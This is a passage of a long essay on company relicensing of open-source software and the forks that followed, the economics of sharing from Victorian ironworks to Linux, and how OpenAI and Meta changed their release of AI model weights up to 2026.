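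Contributor agreements matter most when the old licence is copyleft, because the company then needs permission to put outsiders' code under different terms. Under a permissive licence it can do so without asking, just as anyone else can.

### Oracle closes Solaris

Oracle closed Solaris in 2010, with no cloud provider involved. According to Cantrill in *Fork Yeah!*, Sun had opened the system in 2005 because Linux was pushing the price of operating systems to zero. Sun had always earned its money from hardware and support anyway. But Sun asked contributors to assign it their copyright, so Oracle got the right to close their work when it bought Sun.

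On 13 August 2010 a memo from Oracle executives to the Solaris engineers leaked, and Cuddletech's *OpenSolaris R.I.P* (2010) printed long extracts. The executives said Oracle had too few engineers to do everything and did not want competitors to "derive business advantage" from its innovations before it did. Oracle would now publish source code after each full release instead of every night. The blog's author found some comfort in this, and The Register's *OpenSolaris axed by Ellison* (2010) expected other companies to go on building systems from the later code. Solaris 11 came out in November 2011 with no source release. Oracle had not publicly promised one, since the memo was internal and the company declined to comment on it.

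Garrett D'Amore, who worked at the storage company Nexenta, had already announced the illumos project ten days before the memo. He wanted a version of OpenSolaris without the few closed parts that contracts had prevented Sun from publishing, and did not intend to create a fork. He and others wrote replacements for those parts or adapted them from BSD. Until then, in Cantrill's words, outsiders had "the right to fork, but not the power", because important parts were missing and nearly everyone who understood the code worked at Sun.

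Oracle then lost many of those people. Within 90 days the whole team behind DTrace, a tool for diagnosing running systems, had left, and so had the main inventors of the ZFS file system. Nearly all of them joined companies building on illumos. Cantrill worked for one of them, so he had reason to present the fork as a triumph, but illumos has lasted. OpenIndiana, a system based on it, had a new release in November 2026.

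### MongoDB and Elastic write terms for the cloud

On 16 October 2018 the database company MongoDB replaced the Affero licence on its main program with one it had written, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). MongoDB (2018) said that cloud vendors could capture all the value of a successful project "while contributing little back to the community". The company had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade.

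Unlike the Affero licence, the SSPL applies even to a company that runs the program unmodified, and it covers much more code. Anyone who sells the program as a service must publish all the software they use to run that service, including monitoring, backup and hosting tools, so that a user could run a copy of it. Cloud providers can still sell the service, as Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024) explains, but the burden is so heavy that they will often prefer to buy a commercial licence.

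MongoDB asked the OSI to approve the SSPL and later gave up, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. The OSI's definition of open source forbids a licence from restricting other software that people distribute alongside the licensed program.

Users could keep versions released before the change under the Affero licence for ever, but MongoDB put later patches for those versions, including security fixes, under the SSPL. In *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change*, Zaitsev (2018) accepted on behalf of an affected company that MongoDB was within its rights, but objected that the change took effect immediately.

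Nobody established a lasting fork of MongoDB, perhaps partly because a fork would have had to stay under the Affero licence. Some large companies avoid that licence, and it would have required a cloud provider to share its changes.

Elastic followed in January 2021, announcing in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that the next version of Elasticsearch would move from the permissive Apache licence to a choice between the SSPL and Elastic's own licence. Apache SkyWalking, a program that relied on Elasticsearch, quoted Elastic's aim of stopping cloud providers from offering Elasticsearch as a service in a notice to its users, *Response to Elastic 2021 License Change* (2021). In *License change clarification*, Elastic said most users would notice no difference because more than 90 percent of its downloads were already under its own licence.

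Elastic had promised not to do this, writing in April 2018 that it had not changed the licence on its Apache code, "and we never will". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, pointed out the broken promise and Elastic's later edit of the page that contained it. AWS had an interest in criticising Elastic because it was the main target of the change. In April 2021 it released OpenSearch, a fork of the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch. Elastic said it would have preferred to work with Amazon but was glad that Amazon would stop using the Elasticsearch name.

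### HashiCorp and Redis

HashiCorp's Terraform lets programmers describe the servers and networks they need in a text file, then sets them up automatically. On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform from the Mozilla licence, a mild form of copyleft, to the Business Source License, which generally allows only non-production use and makes each version open source after several years. HashiCorp said it was targeting companies that competed with it without putting the same effort into development.

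More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider. HashiCorp did not, and on 25 August the signatories announced a fork, later named OpenTofu, which the non-profit Linux Foundation took on. A similar group forked Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, to create OpenBao.

Redis keeps data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. In 2018 its owner, then called Redis Labs, wrote that the program would always remain under the permissive BSD licence, according to CHAOSS's *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025). On 20 March 2024 the company replaced the BSD licence with a choice between the SSPL and a licence of its own. It said cloud providers were profiting from Redis and making the business hard to sustain.

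Eight days later, engineers from several companies that had helped write Redis launched Valkey at the Linux Foundation. They built it from the last BSD-licensed version of Redis and kept that licence. DeVault started another fork, Redict, under a copyleft licence.

### Two companies partly reverse course

Elastic made Elasticsearch open source again on 29 August 2024, after three and a half years, by adding the Affero licence as a third option. Redis also returned to open source by adding the Affero licence as a third option on 1 May 2025. Both companies kept their restrictive licences. MongoDB had abandoned the Affero licence because it considered it too weak against cloud providers.

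The forks continued. Amazon gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation less than three weeks after Elastic's announcement. Valkey was still under the BSD licence in September 2026, when its developers released updates to three generations of the program. In November, Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reported that the federal hosting platform had told existing users to switch to Valkey by 15 January 2027.

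Redict shut down the same month, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026). DeVault advised users to move to Valkey, not back to Redis, because Redis's contributor agreement could let the company tighten the terms again. His concern is reasonable. If outsiders contributed under the Affero licence alone, the company would need their permission to release a closed version containing their code, but the agreement gives it that permission in advance.

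The chronology in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) includes no similar return to open source by HashiCorp.

### Who left, and who came

Foster's 2024 study compared who wrote code before and after three of these changes. It was part of CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities. Foster collected the commits (saved changes) from each program's main repository and identified contributors' employers from their profiles and email addresses, searching by hand when those didn't show an employer. The table counts people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the others. Valkey's figures come from Foster's 2026 update.

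| Original program | Regular outside contributors, year before | After the change | Fork | Regular contributors in the fork's first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 2 in a year | OpenSearch | 9, including 7 from Amazon |
| Terraform | 2 | 2 in a year | OpenTofu | 31 at 11 organisations |
| Redis | 12 | 0 in six months | Valkey | 52 at 13 companies |

Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost no outside contributors before their licences changed. Redis lost all its regular outside contributors, meaning those with at least five commits. The count covered only six months after the change, which made five commits harder to reach, but Foster checked what these people did next and found that they had stopped, apart from one to three commits each that were probably already in progress. Of the 52 regular contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, 22 had previously worked on Redis.

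The complaint that cloud providers take without giving back fits Elasticsearch fairly well, since regular outside contributors made about 1 percent of commits in the year before the licence change. It fits Redis badly, because twelve outsiders, from companies including Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, made 54 percent of the commits, while six regular contributors at Redis made 28 percent. Redis's own staff added far more lines of code, but a few very large changes inflated their total. Neither measure captures planning, support or the cost of running a company, so Redis may still have carried more of the expense, even though these outsiders did much of the programming.

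In *Freeriding and Rebellion*, Foster and Germonprez (2026) studied the online discussions around the same three cases. They conclude that companies used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the rules unilaterally, and that contributors and users then rebelled by forking the software.

Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link (2026), in *Before and After the Switch*, compared contributors in the year before and the year after relicensing at four projects: MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry. Activity stayed level or fell modestly, and they found no mass exodus of outside core contributors. They suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth. Their sample leaves out Redis, which did have an exodus, and company employees made most of the commits at all four projects even before the change. The two studies are compatible, because relicensing drives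 away outside programmers if a project has many of them, and most company-owned projects do not.

Users are harder to count than programmers. Foster used the number of people who bookmark or copy a project on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough measure of its use, and concluded that some users had moved to the forks, especially OpenTofu and Valkey. People can bookmark a program they never run, so these counts are a poor measure of how many moved.

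### Did relicensing make money?

RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared revenue, market value and net income at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. The sample is small because only public companies publish these figures. Confluent changed its licence before it went public, so the study has no figures for it from before the change.

RedMonk studied four companies that had changed their licences and found no clear link between relicensing and a company's value. It disclosed that three of the four were its clients. Revenue kept growing after each change, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was yet profitable.

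RedMonk's comparison is weak evidence that relicensing failed. Companies probably change a licence when they expect competition to slow their growth, so a successful change might only keep revenue growing at the old rate, which is what RedMonk saw. Nobody knows what would have happened without the changes, and HashiCorp's figures covered only a year after its change. The comparison is still evidence against a large, immediate gain in revenue.

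Foster's study cannot show how often forks succeed, because she chose its three cases for having produced forks that survived. She found only two more lasting forks from the recent wave, OpenBao and Amazon's fork of Kibana, and both came from relicensing decisions by HashiCorp and Elastic that her cases already covered. Most companies that relicensed therefore faced no lasting fork.

### What a successful fork needed

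Every successful fork began with a last version that its developers could legally use, but so did Redict, which did not succeed. Redict and Valkey started in the same month from the same version of Redis. DeVault said Redict could not build a large enough community once Valkey was succeeding and Redis had returned to copyleft. Valkey had the outside engineers who already knew the code, and their employers were willing to pay them to continue. Its permissive licence may also have suited those companies better.

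Experienced engineers helped illumos and Valkey a great deal, but OpenTofu managed without them. None of its 31 regular contributors had worked on Terraform before. They could learn from the source code, and their employers had a strong reason to fund the work. Staff of Spacelift, a company whose product relied on Terraform, wrote more than half of the lines added in the first year. Amazon paid for most of OpenSearch, with help from a few people who already knew Elasticsearch. One was a former Elastic employee who had joined Amazon a few months before the licence change.

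Funding can therefore make up for missing experience, at least when the source is complete and readable. Programmers without funding have a much harder time, which is why Fontana thinks forking is now too costly in most cases to be a practical right. The forks that lasted had backing from companies that would have lost business without the program.

A fork also has to win users without the original's name. Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, distinguishes the code, which a fork keeps, from the name, the web address and the update channel. The company usually holds all three, and many users will install its next version without hearing about the fork.

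Forks can also save a program that its owner has abandoned. Hall (2026) reports in *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster* that developers around Rocky Linux, a free operating system, took up the engineering program OpenRadioss after Siemens dropped it. Contributors were soon helping to restore missing components.

### Projects that one company cannot close

Redis changed its licence in a day, but LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has no single owner who could relicense it. Its developers wanted to move to a version of the Apache licence, which is also open source. New contributions have used that licence since 2019, but relicensing the older code took far longer. Hall (2026) reported in *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* that the job was nearly finished in November 2026, after eight years.

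Scattered ownership protects Linux because the kernel is under a copyleft licence, so no company may close code that others own. With permissively licensed software, who runs the project matters more. A company could legally sell a closed version of Valkey that uses everyone's contributions, but it would not control the Valkey name or the other companies' engineers, who could keep developing the open version. The Linux Foundation's *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* argues on these grounds that sudden licence changes are a risk of company-owned software, not of open source in general. The foundation hosts many open source projects and so has an interest in saying this, but none of the relicensed programs described here belonged to a foundation.

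Companies can restrict access to software without changing its licence, even when the software belongs to a foundation. Perforce made the development of Puppet, a tool for managing servers, private, and users responded by creating a fork, OpenVox. Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs, belongs to a foundation, but Buoyant, the company that sponsors it, began charging for the ready-to-run stable releases. Linkerd's source code stayed open, so users who did not want to pay could still build the program themselves.

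## What decided whether sharing lasted?

The company behind Redis could change its licence in a day, but nobody can close Linux. Before the term "open source" existed, economists were studying why competitors share valuable knowledge and why they stop. One of their first examples was the Victorian iron industry.

### Sharing before there is much to sell

In the second half of the nineteenth century, rival iron-makers in England's Cleveland district told one another how their blast furnaces performed. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) gave this kind of sharing its name. The furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80, and the air blown into them rose from 600°F to 1,400°F, which saved a great deal of fuel. According to *Open Source Software Development* (Osterloh and Rota, 2005), nobody understood the chemistry well enough to predict how a new design would perform. Each furnace was an expensive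 experiment, and a firm that heard its neighbours' results learned from far more experiments than it could pay for.

That explains why a firm would want to learn from others. Allen gave three reasons why it would also share what it knew. Secrets were hard to keep, because engineers changed employers and nobody could patent such small changes in design. Owners also competed to build the most daring furnace. Finally, most of them owned ore deposits nearby, which gained value whenever anyone in the district smelted more cheaply. Ore complemented knowledge about furnaces, as IBM's computers complemented its free programs.

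Patents could prevent this kind of sharing. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769 and refused to license it, which frustrated engineers who wanted to improve it. After the patent expired, engineers in the Cornish mining district shared their results, and by the mid-nineteenth century they had quadrupled the engines' fuel efficiency. In *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004), Nuvolari argues that historians concentrated on patents and largely overlooked such districts. Allen suspected that collective invention would matter less once companies did their own research, but Bessen and Nuvolari point to growing evidence that it is not unusual.

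Sharing often ends, though. Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* follows American steel from 1866 to 1885 and personal computers from 1975 to 1985. In both, people experimented and compared results, and some founded companies. According to Meyer, the network of people who shared then disappears if the new companies keep their research secret. At the Homebrew Computer Club, Steve Wozniak passed around the blueprints of the Apple computer he had built. He and other members later formed a company. Members who had trade secrets to protect stopped coming, and the club disbanded in 1986.

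Osterloh and Rota group these cases with flat-panel displays, where 80 of 115 firms published at least one scientific paper in the twenty years before large-scale production. They conclude that firms share while a technology is new because they have much to learn and few sales to lose. A firm may also win others over to its approach by explaining it. Sharing breaks down once most makers settle on one "dominant design" and start competing for customers.

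The Cleveland firms fit this account less well than the computer club does, because they were competing to sell iron the whole time they shared furnace designs. But they did not sell the designs themselves. Whether sharing lasts may depend less on how young a technology is than on whether the people sharing it earn their living from something else.

### Why open source outlasted that stage

On Osterloh and Rota's account, programmers should have stopped sharing in the 1980s, when Unix had become a dominant design and its makers were closing their versions, and they think this nearly happened. Their history of Unix leaves out AT&T's consent decree, which explains the company's behaviour at least as well as the maturity of the technology does. But they are right that the survival of sharing needs explaining, because Linux has been a commercial product for decades. Meyer thought in 2003 that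 open source was partway through the same process as steel and personal computers, but it still has not ended the way the Homebrew club did. Schrape (2017), in *Open source projects as incubators of innovation*, also contrasts open source with earlier collective invention on this point and describes it as an integral part of the software industry.

Software sharing lasted partly because it costs little. Copies are nearly free, and a programmer who fixes a fault for her own use usually has no plan to sell the fix. Large programs are also divided into modules, so hundreds of people can work on the same program without constant meetings. Osterloh and Rota do not think these conditions are enough to sustain sharing. Somebody will eventually make an improvement so valuable that they can earn more by keeping it private than by sharing it, as Watt did, and people who expect this will hesitate to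 contribute.

Two economists, Alfonso Gambardella and Bronwyn Hall, treat copyleft as a cure for this failure of coordination. In an invented example, two firms each earn 5 if both share their improvements to a program and 3 if both keep them closed. If only one shares, it earns 1 and the other earns 7. Each firm earns more by staying closed, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3. Copyleft rules out the 7, because a firm that sells a product built on shared code must pass on its own changes too. Each firm then chooses between sharing for 5 and working alone for 3.

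Somebody still has to enforce the rule, and the burden falls on the enforcer while everyone else gets the benefit. Osterloh and Rota think open source survives because enough people will enforce it anyway. Their best example is KDE, a Linux desktop that depended on a toolkit called Qt. The company Trolltech owned Qt, and its licence was not open source. Linux developers agreed that KDE was excellent, but many refused to endorse it, and some started a rival desktop, GNOME, under copyleft. Trolltech eventually changed Qt's licence. Self-interest alone does not easily explain why people would write a second desktop when a good one already existed.

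Osterloh and Rota give copyleft too much credit, though. FreeBSD and Valkey are open under permissive licences, and TCP/IP has no copyleft. In the example, a firm that expects the other to share stays closed only because its payoff for doing so is 7. But private changes are expensive to maintain, so that payoff might be only 4. Each firm would then share without any rule, as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

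### Careers, complements and free riders

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, were more sceptical about generosity. Many of the people who benefit from free software are well off or work for very large companies, and nobody had explained why programmers should be more altruistic than people in other industries. Nor were they satisfied with the answer that programming is fun, since it could be just as much fun in a commercial team. (In a survey that Osterloh and Rota cite, more than 70 percent of open-source developers said they lost track of time while programming.)

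Lerner and Tirole's own explanation is that programmers share code because it helps their careers. Anyone can read open code and see who wrote it, so a talented system administrator at a small college can show employers and investors what she can do. Lerner and Tirole studied the Apache web server, the Perl language and the mail program Sendmail, and found that companies such as IBM had hired many Apache contributors. Their theory also predicts that volunteers will neglect manuals for beginners, because writing one rarely earns the recognition from other programmers that a clever piece of an operating system does.

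All three projects were successes, so they cannot show what an ordinary contributor gains. Career benefits explain why a person would work on open code, but not why a company would leave its code open. Lerner and Tirole argue that companies gain through sales of complementary products. Red Hat makes more money on support if Linux does well, and Intel sells more chips if the operating system is free. But Red Hat's competitors gain too, and each company would prefer another to pay, so Lerner and Tirole expected corporate subsidies to stay limited unless the companies formed a consortium. They were too pessimistic about Linux, which hundreds of employers support, although a foundation project such as Valkey looks rather like the consortium they had in mind.

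Lerner and Tirole also noticed that companies struggle to convince outside developers that shared code will stay public. In 1998 Netscape published part of its browser's source code as Mozilla and at first received only about two dozen postings from outside developers. The two economists guessed that much of the exciting work was already done, and that a company could not credibly commit to keeping all the code public. Netscape had initially insisted on a right to put outsiders' work under a proprietary licence. Mozilla did much better later, when its code became the Firefox browser.

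Apache began without a company in charge. The University of Illinois had given away the source of its web server, and then several of its programmers left to start Netscape. Brian Behlendorf, who ran the website of *Wired* magazine, and six other users grew tired of waiting for the remaining staff to respond, so they pooled their own fixes. By September 1999 Apache ran 55 percent of publicly visible web servers. Sharing at MIT's laboratory had collapsed when Symbolics hired away its programmers, but Apache's founders were in a better position because they had the source, knew it well and needed it for their jobs.

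### What people expect of their successors

In *Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009), each generation of researchers decides whether to disclose its results or keep them secret. Disclosure benefits them more if later researchers use the results, while the benefit of secrecy is the same either way. The right choice therefore depends partly on a guess about what later researchers will do.

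Suppose, with invented numbers again, that secrecy is worth 5 to a researcher, and disclosure is worth 2, plus another 6 if the next generation builds on the work. Researchers who expect that to happen will disclose and get 8, and those who don't will keep their work secret and get 5. Both patterns can sustain themselves, and Mukherjee and Stern find that where both are possible, society is better off with the open one. But if a new market raises the value of secrecy to 9, researchers will choose secrecy whatever they expect from the next generation. A norm of sharing can therefore fail because secrecy has become more valuable, or merely because people have stopped trusting others to follow the norm.

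The model treats the value of secrecy as given, but that value depends partly on the law. Gans, Murray and Stern, in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, find that patents and publications can complement each other, so stronger legal protection sometimes makes firms more open. Copyleft similarly depends on copyright to keep software open.

### When does a company gain by releasing?

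Lerner and Tirole's starting point for a company that is thinking of opening its code is that it must expect to earn more on a complement. A fuller version of the test needs four amounts, all in profit per year:

- *C*, the added profit on complements;
- *V*, the value of improvements that outsiders send back;
- *D*, the direct sales it loses because people can get the program free;
- *R*, the cost of the advantage it gives to rivals.

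The company gains by releasing if *C* + *V* > *D* + *R*.

Here is an invented company that writes a database and sells support for it. The figures, in millions of dollars, are also invented, and only the direct sales change.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added profit on support (*C*) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Outside improvements (*V*) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct sales lost (*D*) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
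| Advantage to rivals (*R*) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Net gain from releasing | +4 | +1 | −4 |
| More profitable choice | open | open | closed |

The company switches once the direct sales it is giving up exceed 5 million. Its managers could have sincerely promised in year 1 to stay open forever. Keeping that promise would have cost them nothing then but costs 4 million a year in year 7, so they could switch without having become greedier.

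In the table, closing the program recovers everything in *D* and *R*, but the last open version remains available. Suppose customers and rivals can carry on with a fork, so that closing in year 7 recovers only half of the 12 million. The company would then gain 6 million and lose 8 million, so it should stay open. The threat of a fork can therefore protect users even if nobody starts one, but only if the company believes the threat before it closes the program. The threat did not deter Elastic or Redis.

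The amounts also depend on who else is in the market. *C* includes only the company's own share of the extra business. When Amdahl began to sell computers that ran IBM's free operating systems, it took some of that business, and IBM's *C* fell.

The condition applies only to an owner that is free to choose whether to share. The consent decree kept AT&T's *D* close to zero, and Linux has too many owners for any one of them to close it.

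### The cases side by side

| Case | Who paid | What the owner sold | What the law allowed or forbade | Was ownership dispersed? | Could outsiders continue alone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's programs | IBM, through hardware prices | Computers, later programs too | Antitrust law threatened bundling | No | Only with source they already had, on compatible machines | IBM charged from 1970 and withheld new source from 1983 |
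| AT&T's Unix | AT&T | Telephone service, later Unix | A decree kept AT&T out of the computer business until 1984 | No | Not until they had replaced AT&T's code | Closed |
| Berkeley's Unix | DARPA, the university, volunteers | Cheap tapes | A 1994 settlement ended AT&T's successor's suit | Partly | Yes | Open, with closed versions alongside |
| Lisp machine software | MIT, then two companies | Computers | Contracts let MIT use the companies' changes but not add them to the shared version | Partly | Barely; Stallman kept up for two years | Closed |
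| Linux | Volunteers, then employers | Chips, support and other complements | Distributors must offer the source | Yes | Yes | Open |
| TCP/IP | US Defense Department | Nothing | Anyone could implement it | No single owner | Yes | Open |
| Gopher | University of Minnesota | Nothing, then server licences | The university could charge for its own software only | No | Yes, with their own servers | Lost to the web |
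| The web | CERN | Nothing | CERN gave up its rights to the 1993 software | No single owner | Yes | Open |
| Google Talk | Google | Other services | Nothing obliged Google to stay connected | No | Yes, but without Google's users | Google left; the protocol is still open |
| Solaris | Sun, then Oracle | Hardware and support | Assigned copyright let Oracle close later versions | No | Yes, with former Sun engineers | Owner closed it; illumos continues |
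| MongoDB | The company | Hosting and licences | The company could relicense | No; one company had control | Nobody established a lasting fork | Restricted |
| Elasticsearch and Redis | The companies, and outsiders' employers | Hosting and licences | The companies could relicense | Only on paper | Yes, with other companies' money | Restricted, forked, then partly reopened |

Owners mostly closed their work, or began to charge for it, after the work itself had become worth selling. IBM and AT&T both did this, and the University of Minnesota tried to. Often a rival, such as Amdahl or the cloud providers, was already making money from it. A change in who funded the work could have the same effect, as when Oracle bought Sun. Where sharing lasted, its funders generally earned their money elsewhere or, like CERN and the Defense Department, did not need to earn any.

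The column on whether outsiders could continue alone is a poor guide to whether an owner will close a program, because Oracle, Elastic and Redis all closed programs that others could carry on. It is a much better guide to whether an open version will survive, which may matter far more to a user who only wants working software.

Some of the cases fit the release condition badly:

- AT&T barred universities from teaching the source in about 1979, when it still could not sell Unix freely. *D* has to include sales a company merely hopes to make one day.
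- Google did not leave the open chat network to charge for a chat program. Its size meant that disconnecting cost its own users little, and the condition has no term for that.
- Outsiders were doing much of the programming on Redis when the company changed the licence, so *V* was large, and the company promptly lost it. Either the managers thought the cloud providers were costing them even more, or they misjudged what the outsiders would do.
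- Elastic and Redis later reopened. If growing sales were the only thing that mattered, companies would move from open to closed and stay there. Successful forks may have reduced what the companies gained from staying closed, but neither the timing nor the condition proves it.

### Did the norm come first?

Kelty argues that the norms of sharing software grew over about thirty years, out of fights over how to sell software, how to define it in law and how to teach it. The table could suggest something close to the reverse, that commerce wore down an old norm of sharing. In Kelty's view, nothing about source code requires anyone to share it, and he answers the activists' claim that information wants to be free by saying that "information makes people want freedom". He adds that even academics usually published theorems or programs in idealised languages rather than working code.

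Unix is his main evidence. Students who read forbidden photocopies of John Lions's book came to think of themselves as a community partly because they were all breaking the same rule.

This claim is too broad if it covers all sharing. The members of SHARE were trading programs thirteen years before IBM announced unbundling, and they did not need a conflict to see why sharing was useful. But nobody wrote their custom down as a principle. Kelty is much more convincing about explicit rules such as the GPL, which came out of the quarrel over Emacs, and the web's patent policy, which followed a protest by developers.

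Breaking a sharing norm can prompt people to rebuild it, which complicates any attempt to explain outcomes by the norm's strength. When AT&T closed Unix, sharing fell at first. But the closure led Tanenbaum to write Minix, and AT&T's fees helped create demand for Berkeley's free code. In 1985 the norm seemed to have lost, but by 1995 its supporters had two free systems and a licence designed to prevent another such closure.

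### How much can a dozen cases show?

Twelve rows are too few for statistics, and five of them are not independent of each other because they all involve Unix. Berkeley's system began as additions to AT&T's, Linux imitated the same design, Solaris descended from both AT&T's and Berkeley's code, and TCP/IP spread largely through Berkeley's release. An accident in the history of Unix, such as the 1956 decree, therefore affects all five.

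The programs in these studies are also well known. Historians rarely write about open programs that had few users and were abandoned, and there must be an enormous number of those. Lerner and Tirole chose three successes, and Foster's study of relicensing chose three forks that had survived. Kelty points out that many products once existed in far larger numbers than Unix but vanished because nobody moved them to new machines or forked them. If he is right, sharing helps a program last long enough to attract historians, and a list of well-known programs will make sharing look more successful than it usually is.

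Also, several changes that could explain the closing of source code happened at nearly the same time. Between December 1980 and January 1984, Congress and an appeals court confirmed that copyright covered programs, IBM announced that it would withhold source code, and AT&T gained the right to sell computers. The software market was growing fast throughout. The cases offer very little evidence for separating the effects of these changes.

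Comparing similar cases, such as IBM with the rivals that went on bundling, or Redict with Valkey, helps somewhat. But even these pairs differed in more than one way. The two forks, for example, had different licences as well as different backers.

The release condition is hard to test because nobody outside a company can observe *V* or *R*, so people can easily choose values afterwards that make any decision look rational. A fair test would start from things people can see beforehand, such as how much a company could earn by selling the program directly and whether it has a complement to sell instead. If a company with large potential sales, no complement and no likely fork kept its program open for years, that would count against the condition. None of the twelve cases clearly fits that description, but nobody looked for one that did when choosing them.

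## How has the release of AI model weights changed since 2015?

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit with wealthy donors and no product, so at first it lost no sales by sharing its work. In its founding announcement, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. It did not mention weights or promise to release every model.

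At least one of OpenAI's leaders did not expect its openness to last. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruiting. OpenAI did not publish the email until 2024, during a legal dispute with another co-founder, Elon Musk.

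### OpenAI holds back one model and sells the next

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published a small version but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam, abuse and false news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. But OpenAI was not yet selling any model and eventually released the weights, so safety is a believable reason for the delay.

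In June 2020 OpenAI launched a commercial service that let customers use GPT-3 without receiving the weights. It gave one safety reason, that it could cut off anyone who misused the model, and two others: the income would pay for research, and most people could not afford to run such a large model themselves. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

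By 2023 anyone could download better models than GPT-3, but OpenAI still had not released GPT-3's weights. This suggests that commercial reasons mattered more than fear of misuse, which should have faded once equally capable models were freely available. OpenAI may instead have lost interest in an outdated model. When it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety.

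OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until 5 August 2025, when it released two, called gpt-oss, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. To test the safety of gpt-oss before release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

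Releasing gpt-oss probably cost OpenAI few sales, because anyone who wanted its best model still had to go through its service. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into a single score, the larger gpt-oss model gets about 141. OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April, gets 147, and GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss, gets 150.

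### Meta opens, closes and partly reopens

Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later somebody posted a download link on an Internet forum. Like AT&T's lawyers with the leaked Unix tape, Meta asked people to take copies down, but could not recall them all.

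That July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and use commercially, with an exception for very large companies. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same exception. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the day Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that passes the limit later is unaffected. The clause excluded a handful of giants, most of them Meta's rivals, while nearly everyone else could build on Llama. Licensees also had to keep Meta's copyright notice and follow its rules on acceptable use.

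Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for openness in July 2024, with the release of Llama 3.1. He wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and compared Llama to Linux. He also argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike companies that sold closed models, did not make its money by selling access to models. In the release condition, Meta's lost direct sales (*D*) were close to zero.

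A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model if its abilities made that irresponsible, but now he stressed this exception and made no promise about the next model.

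Meta was also rebuilding its AI business. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics had accused it of training Llama 4 on the answers to the tests used to judge it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made one of Scale's founders, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. Wang's new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model. Meta withheld the number of weights, the design, the training data and the training methods. Developers who had built products on Llama could keep using it, but it had no open successor.

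Four months later Meta changed course again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of models distilled from the closed Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It said it would do so within "the next few weeks" (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

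Meta took a little over nine weeks to release the weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October, announced the release of a model with 816 billion weights. This was apparently the promised Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training because outsiders would have the weights. Three days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger series, described in *Muse Wonder* (2026), that customers could use only through its service for developers and its coding tool. Meta compared the new series with Muse Spark 1.3, so the open model was also behind the latest version of its own line.

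| Date | Model | Who could get the weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, until the leak | Non-commercial |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone | Free, except for the largest companies |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone | Free, except for the largest companies |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta | Closed |
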